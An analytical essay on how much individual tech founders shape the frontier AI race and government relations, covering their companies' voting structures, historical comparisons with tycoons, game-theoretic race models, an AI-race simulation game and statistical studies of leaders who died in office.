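# Tech founders and billionaires in the frontier AI race and in relations with governments

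## The founders, their companies and what it means for one person to matter

A small number of people founded, or personally control, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the chips those models run on. "Founder" here covers both groups. Their companies are competing to build more capable AI first, and so are states, in what is usually called the AI race. The founders also deal directly with presidents, ministers and generals. People have long asked whether tycoons change the course of events or only lead changes that would have happened anyway, and the same question applies to these founders' influence on AI and the policy around it.

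Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with them and later sued over its turn towards profit. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, co-founded the research company DeepMind, sold it to Google and now runs Google DeepMind. Musk started xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, and merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook, and is spending heavily to catch up with the leading models. Jensen Huang has led Nvidia since he co-founded it in 1993. Nvidia builds few headline models of its own, but its chips and software are at the centre of nearly every large model project, according to a Business Insider assessment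 that appears in The Week's *Who's who in the world of AI?*

These rivals are also one another's customers and shareholders. Anthropic has a contract to rent computing power from Musk's SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale in November 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

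### What each founder legally controls

Founder control means a founder's legal power to decide for a company, through voting shares, board seats or a trust. Founders usually get it through dual-class stock, in which the company sells shares with few or no votes to the public and the founders keep most of the votes. This has become common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Among companies of all kinds the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have fought the practice for years but keep buying the shares. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies did better than comparable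 stocks in their first three years, though this may only mean that investors accept the arrangement from the most promising companies.

SpaceX is the plainest case of a founder keeping control through shares with extra votes. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its sale of shares to the public. Before the sale, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, investingLive (2026) reported. Investors who objected to the arrangement put his share at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), they also pointed out that only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Because he holds nearly all of the Class B shares, he can't be removed without his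 own votes.

Anthropic has a more unusual arrangement, with five classes of stock set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public can buy Class A, with one vote a share. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N, which has the same claim on profits but almost no votes. A company owned jointly by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders get Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters.

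The founders' 50.1% lets them elect three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The trustees choose their own successors. Readers of the filing disagree about who is in charge. Zinner stresses that a majority of the general vote does not let the founders pick the whole board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Either way, the power belongs to a group. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, and that the share lapses after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Dario Amodei alone has one voice among seven and a little under 2% of the equity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),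 in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, puts each co-founder's holding at about $20 billion in a company worth around $1.1 trillion.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, kept control of OpenAI's business when the company reorganised in October 2025 and held equity then worth about $130 billion, according to the board's chair, Bret Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed the restructuring agreements, says the nonprofit alone appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors, and that a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that it had delayed releases. The group is a critic of OpenAI, so its concession that the nonprofit seems to be attempting some oversight is a bit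 more credible than the same claim from the company would be. Altman's and Brockman's stakes in OpenAI are harder to establish from filings because the company submitted its registration statement confidentially in June 2026, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

The table compares the founders. The entries for Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are approximate and as of 2025.

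| Founder and company | Voting power | Economic stake | Who can dismiss them | Nonprofit, trust or parent above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, SpaceX (with xAI) | 85.1% before the 2026 listing; 79% on the objecting investors' figures | 42% on the same investors' figures | Class B holders, in practice Musk himself | None |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | About 60%, through ten-vote shares | About 13% | The board, which his own votes elect | None |
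| Amodei, Anthropic | One of seven founders who share 50.1% of the general vote | Just under 2%; about 13% for all seven | The board, where the trust elects four of seven directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Altman and Brockman, OpenAI | No founder share class on public record; the nonprofit picks the directors | No public filing | The board | OpenAI Foundation |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No controlling stake | No controlling stake | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
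| Huang, Nvidia | Under 4%, one vote a share | Under 4% | The board, which ordinary shareholders elect | None |

Only Musk and Zuckerberg can outvote everybody else in their companies. Huang and Altman depend on their records and their boards' goodwill. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. His return is a reason not to read too much into the table, because the legal power to remove someone is of little use if staff and investors won't accept it.

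### The comparison with Ford and Rockefeller

In *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026), The Economist tried to measure how today's AI leaders compare with earlier American magnates. It took 11 waves of technology over 150 years, from railways to the internet, and picked the five people in each who did most to control, distribute and popularise the technology. It scored each person on their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, their personal wealth, and a subjective rating of how firmly they controlled the business. To make eras comparable, it scaled the figures by benchmarks such as the GDP or population of the time.

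Henry Ford came first in The Economist's ranking. At his peak he held assets worth well over 1% of American GDP, and his company employed about 0.15% of the population in 1925. His family owned the entire company after 1919. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, was richer, with assets worth about 1.5% of GDP, but employed far fewer people. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh. The Economist attributed Musk's and Zuckerberg's positions mainly to cars, rockets and social media. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose power comes from AI, all ranked in the bottom half.

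The wealth gap is real. Amodei's $20 billion is less than 0.1% of American GDP, so by that measure his fortune is less than a tenth of Rockefeller's even after Anthropic's record listing, which came after the comparison. The control scores may have become outdated faster than the wealth figures. Anthropic's founders now have a majority of the general vote, and xAI's merger into SpaceX makes it harder to separate Musk's rockets from his AI.

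A bigger problem is that the index includes employment. AI companies need enormous computing power but relatively few staff, so their leaders will rank lower however much they influence governments or the direction of the technology. The Economist concedes that few past tycoons had the same potential to shape so many industries, and that AI is still young. Ford's company was making about $1 billion a year in today's money ten years after its founding, while OpenAI at the same age had yet to make a profit. The ranking is decent evidence that today's AI leaders are smaller economic figures than Ford was, but much weaker evidence about whether they matter to the AI race.

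### Four ways a founder can exert influence

A founder can start or fund a competitor, decide how fast and how cautiously a company moves, get access to officials, or supply or withhold a service the state needs. These require different resources, and a founder may be strong in one and weak in the others.

Starting a competitor takes money and a reputation that attracts researchers, but not the consent of any existing company. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic this way. Musk has done it twice, first as a co-founder and funder of OpenAI and then with xAI. Bezos was close to raising $10 billion for an AI laboratory codenamed Project Prometheus, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Week. Each new company adds a rival whatever its founder's motives. Amodei, for example, gave concerns about safety as a main reason for leaving OpenAI.

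Founder control matters most directly in decisions about pace and caution, such as when to release a model, how much testing to do first, and how much computing power to order. But a founder with voting control still faces pressure from competitors and creditors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. By Zinner's account, Anthropic has also signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. A chief executive who wanted to slow down would still have to pay those bills. Zinner adds that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights as pressure.

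Access is the easiest kind of influence to see. On 29 September 2026 Amodei and Zuckerberg stood outside the West Wing while President Trump briefed the press after a meeting with AI executives. Earlier magnates went further. The Economist reports that the banker and industrialist Andrew Mellon kept running his business empire while he was treasury secretary.

Founders also gain leverage by supplying the state, since officials who depend on a service have to care about the supplier's terms. During the financial panic of 1907, the banker J.P. Morgan in effect acted as America's central bank. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly to avoid relying on a private banker again. The American military already uses AI tools from several of today's founders' companies, and The Economist describes Altman and Musk as keener on this than Amodei. How long this leverage lasts depends on how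 quickly a government can find another supplier or build the service itself.

### Counterfactual effect and replaceability

Judging whether a founder made a difference also requires estimating their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. This depends heavily on replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else would have taken the same step, and how much later.

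Suppose a founder launches a new kind of AI product. Without that founder, another company would launch it 6 months later with probability 0.8, or 24 months later with probability 0.2. The founder therefore brought the product forward by an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 + 4.8 = 9.6 months, although the most likely figure is 6 months. Half of the average comes from the 24-month case, in which nobody else was close behind, so the estimate depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to know. If that probability is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the average rises to 11.4 months.

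The problem gets worse if there is some chance that nobody else would ever have done it. If we move 0.05 of the probability from the 24-month case to "not within ten years", counted as 120 months, the average becomes 4.8 + 3.6 + 6 = 14.4 months, and the 5% possibility contributes more than either of the others. People who disagree about how much a founder mattered may agree about every recorded event and differ only about that 5%.

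How much nine or ten months matters depends on the field. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and around $1.1 trillion about 20 months later, so in this industry a few months can decide who leads. If a founder holds back a risky model and a rival releases a similar one two months later, that restraint gained the world two months, plus whatever people did with them. A figure in months also leaves out that a replacement might take the same step differently, with other safeguards or customers.

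Influence on government policy is more naturally expressed in probabilities. Suppose a rule had a 70% chance of adoption anyway, and a founder's visit to the White House raised this to 80%. The rule passes, and newspapers report that the founder asked for it and got it. But if such a visit never stops a rule that would otherwise have passed, seven out of eight rules that pass after one would have passed without it. In the eighth case the visit made the difference, but the meeting, the request and the result look the same as in the other seven.

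A founder's visible influence does not prove that things would have gone very differently without them. The founder who moves first gets the credit, and a rival who was six months behind may then drop the project or look like an imitator, which hides the evidence that someone else would have done it. Officials tend to invite people whose views they already like, so a founder's access to them may not mean the founder changed their minds. Founder control is weak evidence too. Musk's votes mean that nobody inside SpaceX can overrule him, but they don't show what OpenAI or Google would have built without him.

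The Economist runs into this difficulty when it calls tycoons necessary for innovation. It has some evidence, including a 2023 paper in which Shari Eli and colleagues found that Ford's development of the cheap Model T largely explains why Americans were the first to adopt cars widely. That is a fairly strong claim about what would have happened without the Model T. The ranking itself can't supply such evidence, because its method guarantees five leading figures for every technology, however easily someone else might have taken their place. Even if each wave did need somebody like Ford, most of the people who filled that role may have been replaceable.

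It is just as possible to underestimate someone's influence. When a founder talks colleagues out of a release, or a board committee delays one, there is no public event to notice. The public learned of OpenAI's delayed releases through Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit about something else.

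## What theories, models and simulation games say about leaders in a race

The oldest argument that inventors are replaceable rests on simultaneous discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 cases in science and technology in 1922, and that the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961. For example, Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s. Allport's *Social Change* (1924) summarises Ogburn's theory that inventions are inevitable because the existing culture supplies the materials and ideas an inventor works with. The idea of simultaneous discovery itself seems to have occurred to many people independently. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists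 had all repeatedly pointed it out.

Merton argued in a 1961 passage, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He thought discoveries with only one discoverer were the ones that needed explaining, and that usually the first person to publish had stopped the others. That would explain why scientists worry so much about priority. The historian John Hedley Brooke gives the example of Charles Darwin, whom Alfred Russel Wallace nearly beat to the theory of natural selection.

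Lists like these show that multiple discovery is possible, but not how common it is, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* By Potter's account, Clancy looked at attempts to count it properly and tentatively arrived at a rate of 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries, and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade. These rates are low for a theory of inevitability, but they don't refute Merton, because people seldom keep looking for something that is already in print. Secret discoveries are a better test. Henry Cavendish left many results that nobody knew of after his death, and other scientists later made the same discoveries. This is decent evidence for Merton, but hidden results that nobody ever found again would be missing from the record.

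Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference. They treat such papers as multiple discoveries, and conclude that breakthroughs come more from their historical context than from individual genius. However, they found a long tail in how often multiple discoveries occur, which doesn't fit Merton's assumption of a Poisson distribution, which would hold if independent discoverers turned up at random at a steady rate. Some discoveries are probably much more replaceable than others. The measure is also loose, since two papers can displace the same older work without being substitutes for each other.

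If advances in AI are mostly multiples, meaning that several people make the same discovery independently, removing one founder would perhaps delay a technique by months but wouldn't prevent it. This reasoning covers only what people discover, not who gets it first. Neither of the jet engine's two independent inventors was essential to its invention, but it mattered who was ahead because one worked in Germany and the other in Britain shortly before the two countries went to war.

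### Whether leaders have a choice

Political scientists have had a similar argument about statesmen. The structural side, best represented by Kenneth Waltz, holds that states must look after their own security whoever leads them, because no higher authority protects them. By the same reasoning, if an AI company's chief executive slows down, the company loses researchers, customers and investors to rivals that don't, so people who hurry end up running the leading companies.

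The review *Ideology Realpolitik and US Foreign Policy* describes an unusually rigorous argument of this kind by the political scientist Frank Harvey. After examining Al Gore's personality, his outlook and the views of his likely advisers, Harvey concluded that Gore would in all probability have invaded Iraq had he become president instead of George W. Bush. Many scholars believe he would not have. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* argues that economic size and geography made some form of American primacy likely in the 20th century, but that leaders strongly affected when it came and what form it took.

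There are some striking examples of individual leaders changing what states do. In January 1762, Prussia was close to defeat in the Seven Years' War when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, and immediately made peace. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, argue that European history would look very different if Elizabeth had lived. They think Waltz was wrong to treat human nature as a constant, which can't explain why there is sometimes war and sometimes peace. Leaders vary a lot in ambition, appetite for risk and grip on reality, and this can explain differences in how states behave.

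Byman and Pollack expect individuals to matter most when one person holds most of the power, when the pressures on that person conflict or are ambiguous, and when circumstances are changing fast. They cite Margaret Thatcher's decision to fight for the Falkland Islands as an example of conflicting pressures. The Foreign Office advised against provoking Argentina, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, and the United States wanted a diplomatic solution. Frontier AI is changing fast, and SpaceX and Meta each have one person who holds most of the power. The pressures conflict less, because investors and rivals mostly push towards speed.

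Leaders also create some of the pressures that later constrain them. According to Byman and Pollack, a coalition of industrialists and naval officers made it hard for Germany to stop its naval build-up in the early 1900s, but the coalition formed only after Kaiser Wilhelm II had decided to build the fleet. Anthropic's huge spending commitments may be a similar case, because they look like an outside constraint on the founders but the founders' own company signed them.

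Byman and Pollack admit that they mostly picked exceptional people and cases of war. To show that reckless leaders cause wars, one would also need to count the reckless leaders who kept the peace.

Robert Jervis, who spent much of his career studying how leaders misread one another, was more doubtful. His article *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* dwells on the limits of even well-structured comparisons and counterfactuals, according to Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo's essay in Gavin's roundtable *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Jervis reviewed the American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that the evidence didn't clearly show that their differences explained much of US foreign policy. That is a weaker claim than that the differences had no effect. Two presidents never face quite the same situation, and even someone as careful as Harvey can only guess what a losing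 candidate would have done.

Good Authority, a political science site, uses Jervis's image of a room on fire, in which everyone runs for the door whatever their personality. On this view, leaders are interchangeable in such emergencies and in routine business, but matter in the wide range of situations in between. Byman and Pollack, by contrast, expect individuals to matter more in a crisis. Both can be right if a leader's influence depends on whether several courses of action look reasonable at the time.

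People can disagree about that too. Casler and Yarhi-Milo recall that Winston Churchill warned of German aggression soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain didn't reach similar conclusions until March 1939. A founder who believes that a rival is six months from an unbeatable lead will feel there is no choice but to hurry. Another founder with the same information might not believe this, in which case the supposedly structural pressure depends partly on who is in charge.

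### Leaders who skip the selection process

Gautam Mukunda (2011) tries to explain why leaders usually make little difference but occasionally make an enormous one. He measures a leader's impact against that of the person most likely to have had the job instead. Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln* applies this definition to Jack Welch, the celebrated chief executive of General Electric. The company was very good at picking managers, so the runner-up would probably have done very well too. Mukunda calls this kind of selection filtration. It removes unusual candidates until those who remain are much alike. Sometimes a leader gets the job without being filtered, and if the constraints on that leader are weak, the effect can be very large, for better or worse.

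Mukunda tested this on historians' rankings of American presidents and found that unfiltered presidents varied much more in performance than filtered ones, as he had predicted. He also looked at particular decisions. Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, handled the Louisiana Purchase much as other plausible presidents would have. When Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister, disagreed with his likely replacements over Germany, British policy followed their preferences instead of his. Churchill was unfiltered, and his own preferences decided policy.

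I expect the rankings overstate this somewhat, because historians may give extreme marks to whoever served in extreme times, as Abraham Lincoln did during the Civil War. The sample of presidents is also small, as Mukunda acknowledged in an interview with Koch (2012), *The making of a stellar president*. He also examined eight famously consequential leaders outside democratic politics and found that all eight were unfiltered. But he started from people already known to be consequential, so we would also need to know how many forgotten leaders were unfiltered.

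A chief executive who comes from outside or inherits the job counts as unfiltered, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Picking Presidents*, while Tim Cook of Apple is a typical filtered one. Founders seem to fit the unfiltered category even better, since nobody else was a candidate for their job. If so, Mukunda's theory implies that they are gambles, but offers no way to tell which will turn out well. The comparison with a runner-up doesn't work for founders, though. Without Musk, there would have been no xAI for someone else to run, and the race would have one fewer company. Investors also filter founders to some extent when they decide whom to fund.

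### Racing to the Precipice

Unlike these theories, the simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a way to calculate how leaders' attitudes to each other affect a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

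A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because either AI would work with probability s and the team values its own success by e more than a rival's. But the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en). This safety level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team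 can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks, and the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go below the leader's safety level by at least Δ. The leader can therefore keep its safety level as high as Δ/e, where the runner-up's extra risk from overtaking cancels out the gain, so a narrower lead means less safety.

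The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk by 50 percentage points with two teams but only 20 with five. If each team knows only its own capability, the cut is 11 points with either two or five teams. The risk also falls as capability matters more (a higher µ), because skimping on safety then gains a team relatively little. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, with µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to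 five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when developers know least. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were close to that state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. This is much less true now that companies can test one another's released models, which puts today's race somewhere between the last two columns. Secrecy isn't an obvious remedy because, according to the paper, it can interfere with building trust.

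The percentages should not be taken literally, because the model has one race with one winner and assumes that everybody agrees about how dangerous each safety level is. Its teams have no leaders, so it is unclear whose enmity e stands for. Some of it would be commercial, because a rival's success costs shareholders money even if the founders are friends. Google's stake in Anthropic presumably lowers its enmity toward that company a little. Since every team has the same e, the model can't show what happens when one team replaces a hostile founder with a friendlier one.

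### When personal rivalry matters

A simpler game, offered here only as an illustration, can show this. Two equally capable labs each decide whether to be careful, with a 10% chance of disaster if they win, or to rush, with a 30% chance. If only one rushes, it is sure to win. Otherwise each has an even chance. The values are the same as before: 1 for a safe win, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster. These are one lab's expected payoffs:

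| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0.9(1 − e/2) | 0.7(1 − e) |
| Rush | 0.7 | 0.7(1 − e/2) |

Being careful is the better choice against a careful rival only if e is below about 0.44. If the rival rushes, rushing is better for any e above 0, because holding back lets the rival win and makes the world no safer.

If both founders have an enmity of 0.2, there are two stable outcomes: both are careful, or both rush. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. A founder should be careful if they think there is at least a 39% chance that the rival will be. At an enmity of 0.4, that threshold rises to 88%. So mistrust can cause a race even between two people who don't much mind losing to each other.

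Suppose one founder has an enmity of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The hostile founder rushes whatever happens, and the other, expecting this, rushes too. Replacing the hostile founder with someone at 0.2 can cut the risk of disaster from 30% to 10%. But if both founders are at 0.8, replacing only one changes nothing. Personal rivalry matters most when only one founder is above the threshold, so one person's departure is a poor test of whether rivalry matters in general.

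A low estimate of the danger can have the same effect as enmity. If a founder thinks that rushing carries a 15% risk instead of 30%, the threshold for rushing against a careful rival falls from 0.44 to 0.11, so the founder may rush without particularly disliking the rival.

The bleakest result, that one rusher forces everyone to rush, depends on assuming that a lone rusher always wins. If it wins only 75% of the time, being careful is the better choice even against a rushing rival, as long as e is below about 0.29. The total risk is then 25% instead of 30%. How much freedom a founder has to be cautious depends heavily on how much speed a lab gains by skimping on safety, which the technology largely determines.

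### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the AI race, between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, typically the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams work towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

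In the games, companies nearly always ended up racing when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often gave it low priority themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually broke them.

No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI risk and talked about it in their roles. Somebody championed safety in almost every game, but this didn't guarantee a good ending. On the face of it, these results strongly support the structural view, since dozens of different groups made the same choice in the same position.

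But the game's rules may have produced much of the racing. The game has formal victory conditions, and teams often reached transformative AI together on the last turn. A player who waits on that turn doesn't get to finish, whereas a real company that waits six months still exists afterwards. Players also have nothing to lose if the dice go badly. When players paused development before reaching transformative AI, the outcome was frequently better, so at least some groups did find a way to slow down.

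The games also provide some evidence that individuals matter. Elections that moved the American presidency from a Democrat to a Republican tended to disrupt trust and agreements, but the extent depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The facilitators also found that Americans were not good at switching between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. This makes it hard to tell whether the games reveal anything about presidents, or only what players think presidents are like. The same doubt applies to Western players' portrayal of the Chinese government, which tended to be fairly responsible about safety in their hands.

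Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The results are best read as a list of things that could plausibly go wrong, and the frequencies shouldn't be treated as probabilities.

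The games' biggest gap on the question of founders is in the roles they included. The company teams represented large firms, and startups appeared only as outside shocks. The paper cites Altman's growing role at OpenAI, and his efforts to raise trillions of dollars, as an example of something that is hard to model. No player in the 43 sessions could leave one AI company and later start a competitor, as Amodei and Musk did.

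## Statistical studies of leaders who died or left suddenly

Comparing how a country or company did before and after a leader left can mislead, because leaders often leave because of how things are going. American voters tend to re-elect presidents in booms, and fast growth makes coups less likely. Across countries, one percentage point less growth in a year is associated with about a half-point higher chance of a change of leader, according to Easterly and Pennings (2020) in *Leader Value Added*. If a company fires its chief executive in a slump and then recovers, the new one will get credit for a recovery that might have happened anyway.

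Sudden deaths avoid much of this problem because the timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash has little to do with the economy. Economists treat such a death as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor almost at random. Only the timing is random, though. The successor is whoever was next in line, so these studies compare the dead leader with that particular person. This is close to Mukunda's comparison between a leader and the runner-up, except that here the runner-up takes over.

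### Rulers who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and found 105 who died in office. They dropped 28 assassinations, because assassins may strike when a country is already changing. They also dropped deaths without enough growth data and a few that came too soon after another leader's death. That left 57 deaths, all from illness or accidents. These leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise broadly similar.

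For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But growth hardly changed after many of the other deaths, and the average change over all 57 was almost exactly zero. Leaders could still have mattered, because some bad leaders give way to better ones and some good leaders to worse ones, and these changes cancel out in the average. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction.

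Growth varies enough from year to year that two five-year averages will differ even if nothing important has happened. If a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of σ (how widely it usually varies), the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken squared each change, divided it by this variance and averaged the results over all the deaths. This average, which they call J, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference and higher if they do.

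J came to 1.312, so the variance of growth shifts around leaders' deaths was 31% higher than chance would explain. If a leader one standard deviation better than average adds θ to annual growth, and successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders, the difference between them adds 2θ² to the variance. The extra variance is 0.312 × 2σ²/5, so θ² is 0.312σ²/5. With σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 points a year. That is a very large effect, enough to make a country about 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise be.

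The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Luck alone would produce a J this high about 6% of the time. In a second test, which ranks each change against other periods in the same country, the figure is about 2%. Both tests give stronger results when leaders who had served less than two years are excluded. Jones and Olken also repeated the analysis as if every death had happened five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual at the false dates. This makes it less likely that they had just picked countries with erratic growth.

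They then divided the leaders into autocrats and democrats, using ratings of political systems that were available for 51 of the 57.

| Leaders | Deaths | J | Effect on annual growth of one standard deviation in leader quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.312 | 1.5 points |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.621 | 2.1 points |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.000 | None detected |

Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for the nine who ruled without political parties, and Jones and Olken couldn't detect it for the 15 whose countries had parties. It was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature. The natural explanation is that a leader who needs other people's votes can't do much good or harm alone.

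Another possible explanation is that democracies keep choosing similar people, as Mukunda's theory of filtration would predict. The test detects only differences between a leader and the successor, so it will show no effect if two prime ministers in a row are alike, even if both have great influence. Jones and Olken admit that it is hard to separate the effects of how leaders are selected from the effects of limits on their power. Twenty-two deaths are also too few to rule out a modest effect in democracies.

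### Which leaders matter?

It is much harder to show that a particular leader mattered than that leaders matter in general. Easterly and Pennings tried to do this for every national leader since 1950 by splitting each country's growth into the leader's contribution, a lasting country effect and luck. The leader's contribution had a standard deviation of 1.33 points a year, similar to Jones and Olken's figure, but luck had a standard deviation of 4.58 points. Averaged over a six-year term, the standard deviation of luck falls to about 1.9 points, which is still larger than that of the leader's contribution.

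This makes a leader's growth record a poor guide to their ability. Easterly and Pennings ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true contribution to growth. When they estimated it from average growth during the leader's term, the error was typically 3.2 percentage points. When they assumed that all leaders were identical, it was 1.5. Their own method adjusts each leader's record towards the average, and does so more strongly if the leader served briefly or the country's growth was erratic. Its error was 1.3.

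With this method, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the contributions of only 44 of 646 leaders from zero. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, ranked first. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, was not among the 44, because China's growth was erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings concede that their approach would give too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have changed his country permanently. Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the sample but 36% of the 44. Autocrats seemed to vary more in quality, but growth in their countries was so much noisier that their contributions were harder to detect.

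This is consistent with Jones and Olken, whose method pools many deaths to show that some leaders matter without identifying which ones. Their formula also shows that little can be concluded from a single death. If σ is 6 points, the difference between two five-year growth averages has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points from luck alone. Average annual growth would have to change by more than 7 points after one leader's death before anyone could confidently rule out luck, which is about five times the effect of a fairly good leader.

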